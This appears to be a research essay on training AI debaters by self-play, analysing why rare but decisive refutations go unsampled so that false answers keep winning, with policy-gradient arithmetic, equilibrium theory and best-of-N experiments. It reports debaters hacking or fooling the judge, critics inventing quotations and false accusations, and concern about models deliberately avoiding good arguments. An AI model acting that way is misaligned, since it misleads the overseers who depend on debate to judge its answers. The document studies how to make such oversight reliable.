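# Exploration failure and undiscovered refutations in self-play debate training

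## Debate training and undiscovered refutations

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems to answer questions truthfully even when their supervisors cannot check the answers unaided. Two copies of a model argue about an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusts the model so that it wins more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that debaters who lied would lose, because each debater can win by exposing the other's mistakes.

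However, the model learns only from arguments it makes. Suppose a false answer has a short, decisive refutation that a debater could state, but neither debater ever does during training. The false answer then keeps winning, and the reward keeps strengthening it. The missing argument is called an undiscovered refutation.

### One debate, from question to verdict

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind and published some of the debates in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One problem was to find the smallest possible product of the sums x/y + y/z + z/x and y/x + z/y + x/z, given that x, y and z are positive and the two sums add up to 8.

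One copy of the model, the proposer, showed that the first sum cannot fall below about 3.62, assumed that the sum can reach that value, and used it to compute its answer. A second copy, the critic, had 100 words to reply. It objected that the sum never reaches 3.62 because the three ratios have to be the roots of a certain cubic equation, which has only one real root at that value. The judge, a smaller model, worked through the algebra at length, agreed, and ruled for the critic.

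In longer versions of the game, the proposer can answer the critique before the verdict. Each debater can also reason in a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent sees.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a plain-language companion to the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie. In another of the printed debates, the critic attacked a correct solution with a made-up objection, which the judge rejected.

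### How winning changes the model

The proposer's and critic's rewards sum to one, so the best strategies are the same as in a zero-sum game. Kenton and colleagues sample eight independent verdicts from the judge on each debate. If six favour the proposer, the proposer scores 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's weights stay frozen throughout.

In self-play debate training, a single set of weights is used for both the proposer and the critic, with different instructions for each. Irving and colleagues wanted the two sides evenly matched, because a much stronger proposer could produce lies that the critic couldn't refute. Sharing weights probably has a drawback too, because a model that overlooks a possibility when solving a problem may well overlook it again when criticising the solution.

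Training compares sampled responses with one another. To train the critic, Kenton and colleagues had the model write one solution, sampled several separate critiques of it, and sent each to the judge. An update to the weights then made the better-scoring critiques more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. A critique that was never sampled took no part in the comparison. To train the proposer, they sampled several solutions to one question and continued each through a critique to a verdict. Each role received roughly half of every batch. Over many thousands of these comparisons, the policy (the probabilities with which the model produces each possible response) shifts toward the responses that have been winning.

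This worked fairly well on their mathematics problems. Training a proposer alone against the judge raised accuracy on held-out problems to a peak of 72.6%, but accuracy then fell as the model learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

### The 2018 claim

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this as a question for experiment, but they also proved a theorem about an idealised game. In this game, the debaters have unlimited computation and the judge is a fixed algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its work grows only moderately with the length of the question. Optimal play over a polynomial number of turns then gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can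 solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single debater presents evidence unopposed, the same judge can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The honest debater wins the idealised game because every false answer has some reply that beats it, and an optimal critic makes that reply. Optimal play is a strong assumption, because each side must pick the best of all possible arguments, however hard it is to find and whether or not any training procedure would lead there. Irving and colleagues said that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to such play.

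### A false solution with a short refutation

A problem from the 1988 American Invitational Mathematics Examination illustrates the difficulty. During the day, a boss brings a secretary nine letters, numbered 1 to 9 in order of arrival, and puts each on top of a pile. Whenever there is time, the secretary takes the top letter and types it. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

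Kenton and colleagues print a wrong solution to this problem, from a training run that had no critic. It goes roughly as follows. When the secretary has typed letter 8, any of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible piles. Letter 9 then arrives and goes on top. The secretary types the pile from the top down, so each pile produces exactly one order, and the answer is 128.

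The argument's one error is to assume that letter 9 is always on top of the pile when the afternoon's typing begins. The secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive during the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can fall in any of k + 1 places among them or be absent, so there are k + 2 possible orders, not one. Adding these up over all 128 possible piles gives 448 + 256 = 704, the answer in Po-Shen Loh's *1988 AIME Problem 15*.

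A critic can refute the solution without this arithmetic by writing, "Suppose letters 2 and 5 are left at lunch, and letter 9 arrives just after the secretary has typed 5. The order is 5, 9, 2, and the solution never counts it." The 128 orders in the solution are all valid, so one missing order proves the answer wrong, and a judge who could not solve the problem can quickly check the example.

A critic could also complain that the solution never proves that every subset of letters can be left in the pile (though every subset can be), that it is informal, that it doesn't define a typing order, or that it is vague about the empty pile. Each complaint sounds reasonable, but none bears on whether 128 is correct. Critics in the DeepMind runs learned to make similar complaints, pointing at skipped steps and quibbling over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues found that the quibbles about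 wording occasionally won a few of the judge's votes, though rarely a majority.

A few votes can be enough to steer training. Suppose the model samples eight critiques of the 128 solution. Seven win no votes, and the eighth, a quibble about the empty pile, wins one vote in eight. The quibble scores best, so the update makes quibbles more likely. The proposer scores at least 0.875 every time, so it learns to keep answering 128.

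In the printed run, the judge came close to finding the error by itself. The solution has the secretary type letter 9 first, but the judge's approving summary has the secretary type it last. The solution is wrong because both orders are possible. The judge did not notice the difference and ruled the solution correct.

### How a false answer survives

Suppose training with a critic has finished, and the model still answers 128 and still wins. The critic may never have produced the "5, 9, 2" argument. It may have produced the argument, but the judge misread it and gave no reward. Or the critic may have learned the argument, used it until the proposer gave up on 128, and then lost it for lack of practice, so that 128 could return unopposed. Irving and colleagues raised this kind of cycle as a concern in 2018.

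The remaining possibility does not fit the letters problem, because it requires a flaw that is hard to find. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on debates between people, called it the obfuscated arguments problem. In debates on physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which a few steps were false and neither side could tell which. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for that claim by supporting it with further claims chosen the same way. After enough rounds, some of the claims are false, and even the debater who made them does not know which.

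Barnes and Christiano's toy example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. An honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors and cites a test that proves this without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there is no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. The honest debater can therefore only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound proof. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool anyone, since a judge can learn that factoring is hard. They found the physics arguments more worrying because they saw no reliable way to tell them from honest ones.

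Theorists have since tried to change the rules of debate. In prover-estimator debate, the critic assigns probabilities to the proposer's supporting claims and no longer has to find the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems, those that are "sufficiently stable", which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities do not change the final answer. This work is real progress on obfuscation. It does not help with the letters problem, where the refutation is easy to state and check but the model has not stated it, because rules can reward the right argument only if a debater makes it.

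There is no sharp boundary between a refutation that training happened not to sample and one that would take too much computation to find. A trainer can find an argument that turns up once in a thousand samples by drawing more of them, but one that turns up once in a trillion is practically out of reach. The two cases still need different remedies, and the main focus here is on refutations that are feasible to find but go unsampled.

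All of these cases can look the same from outside, with a false answer, a weak critique and a win for the proposer. Reward curves do not distinguish them. In the DeepMind runs, the critic's reward levelled off early, and accuracy levelled off below what training on correct answers achieved. Kenton and colleagues do not know why. When they trained the critic separately, rewarding it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well, so it had some of the ability it needed. But a critic may recognise that an answer is wrong without being able to say why, and the experiment cannot show whether the missing arguments were never sampled, were sampled but not rewarded, or were forgotten.

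Researchers can check more directly when someone already knows the refutation. They can show the judge the "5, 9, 2" argument, and if the judge still rules for 128, the judge is at fault. They can also search the critiques from earlier in training. If the argument appears there and wins, the critic has forgotten it. If it never appears there, they can sample many more critiques to see whether it turns up. The gap is hard to close because nobody knows the refutation in advance on the questions debate is meant for.

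*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for this reason separates the claim that the best strategies in the game are honest from the claim that training reached those strategies. To support the second claim, UK AISI wanted "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model has not passed up well-rewarded arguments, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to get them. UK AISI worried mostly about models that avoid good arguments on purpose, but training can also miss a refutation simply because it is rare.

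### The decisions, in order

Someone who trains debaters has to settle roughly the following.

1. Does the task suit debate? Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate without training helps only where the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
2. How often does the starting model, before any debate training, write a correct refutation? Sampling many critiques gives an estimate. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, go a step further and keep only the best-scoring sample, as a cheap imitation of what training would do.
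3. What if no sample contains one? Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, point out that reinforcement learning can reach behaviour that was almost absent at the start, through many small changes. Otherwise the trainer has to supply the argument from somewhere else.
4. Does the judge reward a correct refutation when it gets one? Kenton and colleagues had to cap the length of critiques, because in early runs without a cap the critic won nearly every debate by sheer wordiness.
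5. How should training share out the credit between turns, keep the critiques varied, and stop the debaters from going round in circles or forgetting?
6. How much is a wider search for refutations worth, and when should it stop?
7. How can anyone test the result? One of UK AISI's suggestions is to freeze the proposer and go on training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward holds up, that is some evidence that little was left to find. If it drops, the critic has found either a real refutation or a new way to fool the judge, and somebody has to read the debates to learn which.

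## What the optimal-play proof leaves out

The 2018 theorem covers every reply that a critic could make, while training tests an answer only against the replies that the model samples. Irving and colleagues listed as a separate hope that self-play would find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. Their one experiment with machine debaters did not test that hope, because neither player had learned to play. Two players argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a classifier that acted as judge. A search program chose each move after playing out 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. With six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, while the classifier got only 59.4% right from six random pixels. This is decent evidence only that honesty wins when both sides search a small set of moves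 thoroughly.

### How hard training pushes on a rare refutation

Take a simplified model with one question, one proposed answer and a fixed list of possible critiques. The critic keeps a score for each critique, and a formula called the softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. Raising one critique's score therefore makes all the others less likely. The basic learning rule, called policy gradient, changes the scores in whatever direction increases the expected reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the push on the score of critique *a* as

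push on *a* = π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *r̄*)

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the critic writes *a*, *r*(*a*) is the reward for it, and *r̄* is the critic's average reward. The bracket pushes up critiques that beat the average and pushes down the rest, but the π(*a*) in front scales each push by the critique's probability. In practice, a critique is reinforced only when the model writes it, so a rare critique gets very little reinforcement on average, however good it is.

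Suppose the average reward is 0.3, and a refutation with probability 0.00001 wins every vote, for a reward of 1. Its push is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, or 0.00001 × 0.7 = 0.000007. A common bluff with probability 0.3 and reward 0.4 gets a push of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. This is about 4,300 times larger, although the refutation beats the average by seven times as much.

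The refutation can become rarer even while its score is rising. Suppose the other critiques come in thousands of different wordings, each so rare that training noticeably changes only the bluff's score. By the time the bluff makes up 99% of what the critic writes, the combined share of the others has fallen from 70% to 1%, and the refutation has gone from one critique in 100,000 to about one in 7 million.

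Mei and colleagues show how much the starting point matters, using an example with three responses worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best response starts with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, training gets close to the best one within 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, training moves toward the second-best response and takes more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. They computed each update exactly, over all three responses, so the delay was not caused by bad luck in sampling.

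They also proved that exact updates on a list like this always eventually reach the best response. That counts in favour of training, but the guarantee is very weak for rare responses. After *t* steps, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most 5/(*c*²*t*), where *c* is the best response's lowest probability at any point. If *c* is 0.00001, this bound stays above 1, the largest possible shortfall, for the first 50 billion steps. Actual progress may be far faster than this worst-case bound.

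Training can be even slower on problems with several decisions in a row. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a sequence of decisions in which the score of the best choice keeps falling until the policy has improved at other points in the sequence. A debate could have the same structure if a refutation earns reward only after the critic has learned to defend it in a later turn.

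### Whether the refutation ever appears

Actual training runs learn from sampled critiques. The refutation gets a push of about 0.7 in about one of every 100,000 critiques and no credit in the rest, which gives the average push of 0.000007. It therefore matters whether a run ever samples the refutation.

If a critique has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if training visits a question 200 times and samples 64 critiques on each visit, *n* is 12,800.

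| Probability of the refutation | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12.8 | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 1.28 | 72% |
| 0.00001 | 0.128 | 12% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0128 | 1.3% |

A single appearance doesn't make the refutation common either. With the step size that Mei and colleagues used, and an update after every sample, one win multiplies the refutation's probability by about 1.3, so the next appearance is still about 76,000 samples away on average.

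Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, showed how sampling affects the guarantee of eventual success. The plain rule keeps the guarantee, in the sense that the chance of any given shortfall approaches zero as training continues forever. A faster rule called natural policy gradient, the prototype for the widely used PPO algorithm, can lose it. If the model happens to sample a mediocre response early, the update raises that response's probability so much that the model keeps sampling it, until no other response has any probability left. They call this a "vicious circle". They also proved that any rule that learns only from its own samples can either be slow and certain to succeed, or be faster and have some chance of failing permanently.

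The proofs assume a single decision and noise-free rewards, so they don't directly apply to language models. Still, the learning rules people prefer for speed may be more likely to permanently lose a rare refutation.

### A wrong answer that no sampled reply beats

So far the proposer has been fixed. In self-play it also learns, adapting to the critiques it actually receives. The letters problem, where the tempting answer is 128 and the right one is 704, shows what can happen. The invented numbers below give the proposer's share of the judge's votes, and the critic gets the rest.

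| Proposer's answer | Critic quibbles about wording | Critic says "5, 9, 2 is missing" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 704 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The critic reads the answer before replying. A critic that always picks its best reply will refute 128 and quibble about 704, so the proposer earns nothing for 128 and 0.85 for 704. Optimal play therefore gives the right answer, 704, in line with the theorem.

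Suppose the critic only quibbles. The proposer earns 0.90 for 128 and 0.85 for 704, perhaps because the longer correct solution offers more to quibble about. Training then pushes the proposer towards 128, the wrong answer. Once it answers 128, switching to 704 would lower its reward, and the critic gains nothing by rewording its quibbles. The critic would gain 0.90 by refuting 128, but it never writes the refutation. With these numbers, the critic would have to refute 128 in about 6% of debates before the proposer had any reason to switch, so an occasional lucky sample would not be enough.

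A pair of strategies is a local equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own strategy slightly, and a global equilibrium if neither can gain by changing it in any way. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) points out that gradient methods can reliably find local but not global optima of a single objective, and that nobody should expect them to find global equilibria in games. In the simplified model with a separate score for every critique, the gradient on the refutation's score never quite reaches zero, so the critic is on a very flat slope rather than at a local equilibrium. A language model has no separate score for each critique, so its training can stop completely at a point where no small change to the weights helps, even though a large one would.

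### The three parts of UK AISI's convergence claim

In its safety case sketch, UK AISI needs the claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. It divides the claim into three:

1. An efficient equilibrium exists, meaning that models with realistic amounts of computation could play it.
2. Training has converged to a local equilibrium.
3. That local equilibrium is approximately a global one.

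UK AISI wanted a proof that the critic would need at most a polynomial factor more computation than the proposer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) provides one for the protocol in which the critic assigns probabilities to the proposer's supporting claims. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The theorem concerns equilibria in which the proposer commits to a strategy and the critic then chooses its best response. The two main conditions are that the proposer can answer every sub-question its argument raises, and that small errors in those answers have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Under these conditions, the proposer correctly answers a fraction of more than 1 − 5ε of questions in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, where ε is a chosen error level.

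"Approximate" is a strict requirement here. It means that neither side could gain as much as ε/ρ^(*d*+1) by changing strategy, where *d* is the number of rounds and ρ measures how strongly errors in sub-answers affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate ρ = 4 for a claim about what the majority of drug studies found. With ρ = 4, five rounds and a target of 95% correct answers, the limit is about 0.0000024, although the last round alone can be worth a full point. An overlooked reply worth one point on one question in 400,000 would exceed that limit.

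The proof constructs a good critic by repeated correction. It starts from equal probabilities, looks for a test that can tell them from the true answers, adjusts them, and repeats until no test works. The number of corrections is limited, which keeps the critic's computation down. But the proof assumes that someone finds each test and can compare with the true answers, so it shows that a good critic exists but not how to train one. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a method that converges to the equilibrium. They add that the proposer's average payoff can be used to check whether training has succeeded, but this works only if the critic is close to its best response, because a dishonest proposer can also earn a high payoff from a critic that misses its best replies.

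Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train this protocol with a one-billion-parameter language model on questions about long passages. The debaters settled into uninformative play or exploited the critic's weaknesses, which Guan and Hou blame on a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient training can learn. This is only a small warning, because training ran for at most 100 iterations, with the proposer updated only every fifth. The model was also weak enough that it might fail at almost any protocol, since before training the critic sometimes failed even to output a valid probability.

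**Local convergence.** UK AISI would look for diminishing returns from further training and check that the outputs seem roughly reasonable. A flat reward curve is poor evidence of convergence by itself, because both players can keep changing while their win rates stay level. Kenton and colleagues therefore played proposers and critics from slightly different points in training against each other. Later proposers did better against a fixed critic up to about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics did better against a fixed proposer for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

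This is good evidence that learning had more or less stopped. It is weaker evidence of a local equilibrium, since gradient training in zero-sum games can settle at points that are not even local equilibria, as *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019) shows. It also can't reveal a refutation that every version of the critic missed, because all the opponents came from the same run.

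**From local to global.** UK AISI has the least evidence for the step from a local equilibrium to the global one, which is the step an undiscovered refutation can block. To show that training could feasibly reach the global equilibrium, it cites the speed with which computers can solve leader-follower games when all the strategies fit in a table. It calls this evidence weak because debate is not such a game. If a critic had 1,000 sensible choices for each of 100 words, the table would need 10³⁰⁰ entries for the critiques of a single answer. UK AISI also suspects that debate may be an especially slow case, because a model may know something through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and a deductive argument for it could require an enormous tree of claims.

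UK AISI's argument that training would end at the global equilibrium, rather than somewhere worse, relies on its view that the main danger is deliberate avoidance, which its exploration guarantees target. It describes this view as "mostly a hunch" and leaves the space for evidence blank. It separately lists the possibility that training gets stuck in a local minimum, and says it has no good evidence against that. A refutation that isn't sampled because it is rare falls under this second possibility, so even a perfect test for deliberate avoidance would not address it.

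### Why training might get there anyway

UK AISI expects that enough training will generally bring models close to equilibrium, because good play earns reward and reward strengthens good play. Irving and colleagues add that self-play supplies its own curriculum, since both debaters start out weak, each needs only to beat the other, and every improvement by one forces the other to improve. By 2018, self-play had produced extremely strong players of Go, chess and shogi.

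The strongest point is that a language model doesn't learn each refutation separately. A critic may learn on easier problems to look for a case the solution has left out. It uses the same weights to critique the letters problem, so this learning would make "5, 9, 2" more likely there before the critic has ever written it. In the earlier arithmetic, the probability would only have to rise from 0.00001 to about 0.00023 to give the critic a 95% chance of sampling the refutation within 12,800 critiques. Practising the skill on thousands of other questions could easily produce that 23-fold rise.

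The critic can also refute the 128 solution by citing any of the 576 valid orders it leaves out. The probabilities of citing each order add up, but they probably rise and fall together, since finding nearly any of these orders depends on noticing that letter 9 need not come first.

Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that training can restore good play that has become rare. They instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, which sharply cut its initial accuracy. Training still raised accuracy to about the same peak as without the instruction, and the proposer ended up ignoring the instruction. However, the model could already solve many of these problems without the instruction, so this was an easier test than finding an argument the model has hardly ever produced.

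The optimists are right only if three conditions hold. First, the training questions must include enough on which the critic already produces the relevant kind of refutation often enough for it to be sampled. Second, the judge must reward such refutations on those questions more than it rewards bluffing, because bluffing generalises too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Third, useful habits must spread to the harder questions before the critic settles into a different strategy.

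Go is an imperfect precedent for debate training because its rules determine the winner without error, and because AlphaZero, the program Irving and colleagues had in mind, searched through possible continuations as it trained. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, used a fallible judge and sampled critiques directly from the model.

The rise needed also depends heavily on how rare the refutation is at the start. With 12,800 samples, a 23-fold rise is enough if the refutation starts at one in 100,000, but a rise of more than 200,000-fold is needed if it starts at one in a billion.

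## Sampling critiques before training

Before training a critic, a trainer can test whether the starting model ever produces correct refutations. The trainer collects answers with known errors, has the model write many critiques of each, and has someone mark which critiques are correct refutations. The share marked correct indicates how often training will have a correct refutation to reinforce.

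### Estimating pass@k

The usual summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimator, which its authors devised for computer programs. For critiques, the trainer samples *n* of them, counts the *c* that are correct, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* critiques that contain no correct one.

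Suppose the model writes 50 critiques of the 128 solution to the letters problem, and one of them makes the "5, 9, 2" argument. The chance that a random group of ten misses that critique is C(49, 10)/C(50, 10) = 40/50, so the pass@10 estimate is 0.2. Computing 1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ from the success rate of 1/50 gives 0.18 instead. This second method underestimates pass@10 on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

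The pass@10 estimate of 0.2 is still very rough. With one success in 50 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0.05% to 10.6%, which corresponds to a pass@10 between 0.5% and 68%. A more precise estimate requires sampling more critiques.

A sensible choice for *k* is the number of critiques that training will compare for each solution. If training compares eight, pass@8 in this example is 0.16, so about one comparison in six would include a correct refutation.

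*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the estimator: independent samples and an *n* that is reasonably large relative to *k*. A trainer would violate independence by showing the critic its earlier attempts or by stopping at the first success. Five complaints within one critique count as one sample.

The calculation has to be done separately for each wrong answer and the results averaged, because some errors are much harder to spot than others. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model repeatedly review 110 programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading flagged 10.7% of them on average, and eight readings together flagged 30.0%. If every program had had the same 10.7% chance of being flagged, eight independent readings would have flagged about 60%. The reviewer flagged some programs easily and kept missing most of the others.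 Reviewers from three model families all missed 57 of the 110.

These figures probably overstate how often the reviewer could have refuted a program, since a reviewer can flag a defective program for the wrong reason. The same eight readings flagged 16.0% of correct programs. When Dong added one sentence to the prompt telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the reviewer flagged 25 of 56 defective programs in a single reading, up from 10, though false alarms may have risen as well. A trainer who finds no refutations should therefore try a few other prompts before deciding that the model can't produce any.

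### Choosing the wrong answers and marking the critiques

The best wrong answers to use are probably the starting model's own, on questions with known solutions, because the critic will face similar answers in training. Planting errors by hand is easier. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) did this but cautions that natural errors may be more varied and harder to detect. Another option is a ready-made collection, such as the one in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), which contains 324 incorrect solutions to programming problems. For each one, a model has to find an input that makes the solution fail.

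In formal mathematics, a computer can check whether a refutation is correct. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started from proved theorems and removed one assumption from each. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime, but without "greater than 2" the claim is false, because 2 is prime. The model had to propose a counterexample and write a proof, which the proof checker Lean then checked. This method produced about 575,000 candidate problems, though some may have no counterexample, because a theorem can remain true without one of its assumptions. The trained model's success rate on a single attempt was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest model they compared it with. On hard problems, however, the model produced no correct counterexamples, so training had nothing to reward. Sampling before training is meant to predict this problem.

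A trainer also needs to confirm that the answers labeled wrong are wrong, because a critic can't refute an answer that the question allows. In Dong's study, two models reviewed the 57 missed programs and judged that for 44 of them, the written specification did not settle what the program should do.

Outside formal mathematics, critiques can be awkward to mark. In one example from the best-of-N experiments by Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with several arms of equal length, but it used a wrong formula. The critic picked the case of two arms with one point each, correctly rejected the formula's answer of 6, and said that the right answer was 4. The right answer is 5, because the first step from the centre always reaches one of the two points and reaching the other takes four more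 steps on average. The critique completely convinced the judge.

The critic had found an input on which the program fails, but had miscalculated what the program should return. Someone who checks only whether the program fails on that input would mark the critique as correct, but someone who checks the argument would not. Both marks are worth recording. A critic that often finds the right case but gets the arithmetic wrong is much closer to a refutation than one that quibbles about wording, but rewarding it may teach it that the arithmetic doesn't matter.

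The judge should not grade the critiques. A trained debater may learn to exploit the judge's errors, so a critique that persuades it is not necessarily correct.

### Nested best-of-N

A pass@k estimate covers only the critic. It doesn't reveal whether the critic's refutations would lead the proposer to give better answers. Nested best-of-N imitates the incentives of both sides, without changing any weights:

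1. Sample several solutions to one question.
2. Sample several critiques of each solution.
3. Have the judge score every pair of a solution and a critique by how likely it thinks the solution is to be correct.
4. For each solution, let the critic pick the critique that leaves the lowest score. This becomes the solution's value.
5. Let the proposer pick the solution with the highest value, and compare it with the known answer.

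Here is a small example with invented scores for two solutions to the letters problem and four critiques of each.

| Solution | Judge's score after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (wrong) | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 704 (right) | 0.70, 0.65, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The 0.05 is the score after the "5, 9, 2" argument. If the critic picks a critique at random, the proposer does better with 128, which has the higher average score. If the critic picks the most damaging critique, the score for 128 falls to 0.05 and the proposer chooses 704. But if none of the sampled critiques contains "5, 9, 2", the lowest score for 128 is 0.90, and the proposer chooses 128 however carefully the critic picks.

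In a longer debate, the model also writes several rebuttals to each critique. The proposer picks the one that most improves the judge's score, and the critic chooses its critique taking that rebuttal into account.

Arcadia Alignment also varied how hard each side searched. The team sampled one large pool and calculated what would happen if a player drew *n* items from it at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the best. Changing *n* let them simulate many search strengths with a single pool. In a pool of *N* items, the item ranked *r* from the bottom is kept with probability (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. The first term is the chance that no draw beats it, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse.

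The formula implies that a moderate search can leave a wrong answer with the highest average score even when the pool contains a decisive refutation. Suppose "5, 9, 2" is one of 50 critiques in the pool, and the other 49 each leave 128 with a score of 0.90. A critic that keeps the best of ten draws uses the refutation only 18% of the time. The average score for 128 is then 0.18 × 0.05 + 0.82 × 0.90, or about 0.75, which still beats 704.

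### What Arcadia Alignment found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge. The judge answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and its score was the probability it gave to "yes". The team repeated the tests with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12B as judges.

The 28 questions were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, theorems to prove in Lean from miniF2F, and visual grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The team chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% and at most 60% of eight attempts. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That came to about 52,500 calls and $500 per question, plus roughly $3 for judging.

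Nearly all the calls were for rebuttals. If each call cost about the same, the solutions and critiques without rebuttals would cost roughly $25 per question, and 50 critiques of a single wrong answer would cost about 50 cents. A trainer could therefore estimate pass@k for hundreds of wrong answers for less than the cost of one full tree.

With no critic, picking the solution the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy while the proposer's win rate rose, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding a critic raised accuracy and lowered the proposer's win rate on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate.

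Debates give the judge more text to read, so the team checked whether the extra computation alone explained the gains. They gave a proposer without a critic as many additional thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean. The broad pattern also held on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet only sometimes got right. In a separate test on the programming problems, letting the judge reason before its verdict made little difference except when there was no critic.

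The most relevant result is that letting the critic keep the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of using one at random, made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three domains. On programming problems with a rebuttal, a stronger critic seemed to help a little, but the confidence interval was consistent with no effect. Optimising the rebuttals also added little.

Results differed between questions in ways the average did not show. A more selective critic did raise accuracy on five of the ten programming problems, where some critiques included a numerical counterexample and others did not. In a weaker critique of the tree problem, the critic tested the same two-armed case but wrongly calculated that the formula was right, which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. The stronger critique reduced that chance to zero.

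On another problem, a more selective critic made things worse. The program searched for the cheapest combination of machines using a method that can miss the lowest cost when costs rise and fall unevenly. The critic correctly identified this weakness but never found an input on which the program failed. It tried two sets of numbers, got some of the arithmetic wrong, and acknowledged that the program handled both. Choosing more carefully among critiques did not help because none of them contained a counterexample.

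### Why the null result is weak evidence

The null result could mean that one ordinary critique is enough and there is little point in training the critic. There are several reasons to doubt this, most of which come from Arcadia Alignment itself.

The team turned off the critics' hidden reasoning to save money, so a critic had to start listing flaws before it had worked out where the error was. It would often raise a few, find that they were not errors, and only then reach a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to distrust it. Kenton and colleagues' training setup gives the critic a private scratchpad, which should reduce this problem. A critic that can think first may gain much more from selection.

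The proposer may also have searched too little. A stronger critic helps most once the proposer has learned to produce solutions that fool an ordinary critic, but in most of these settings the proposer's accuracy was still rising when the search ended. On programming and grid puzzles with a rebuttal, accuracy was already close to the maximum, so a better critic could not have raised it much, and harder questions would be a fairer test.

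The measurements were also noisy. As a player becomes more selective, the result depends on fewer items in the pool, so the experiment was least precise where a strong critic should have had the largest effect. With only 28 questions and one set of prompts, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

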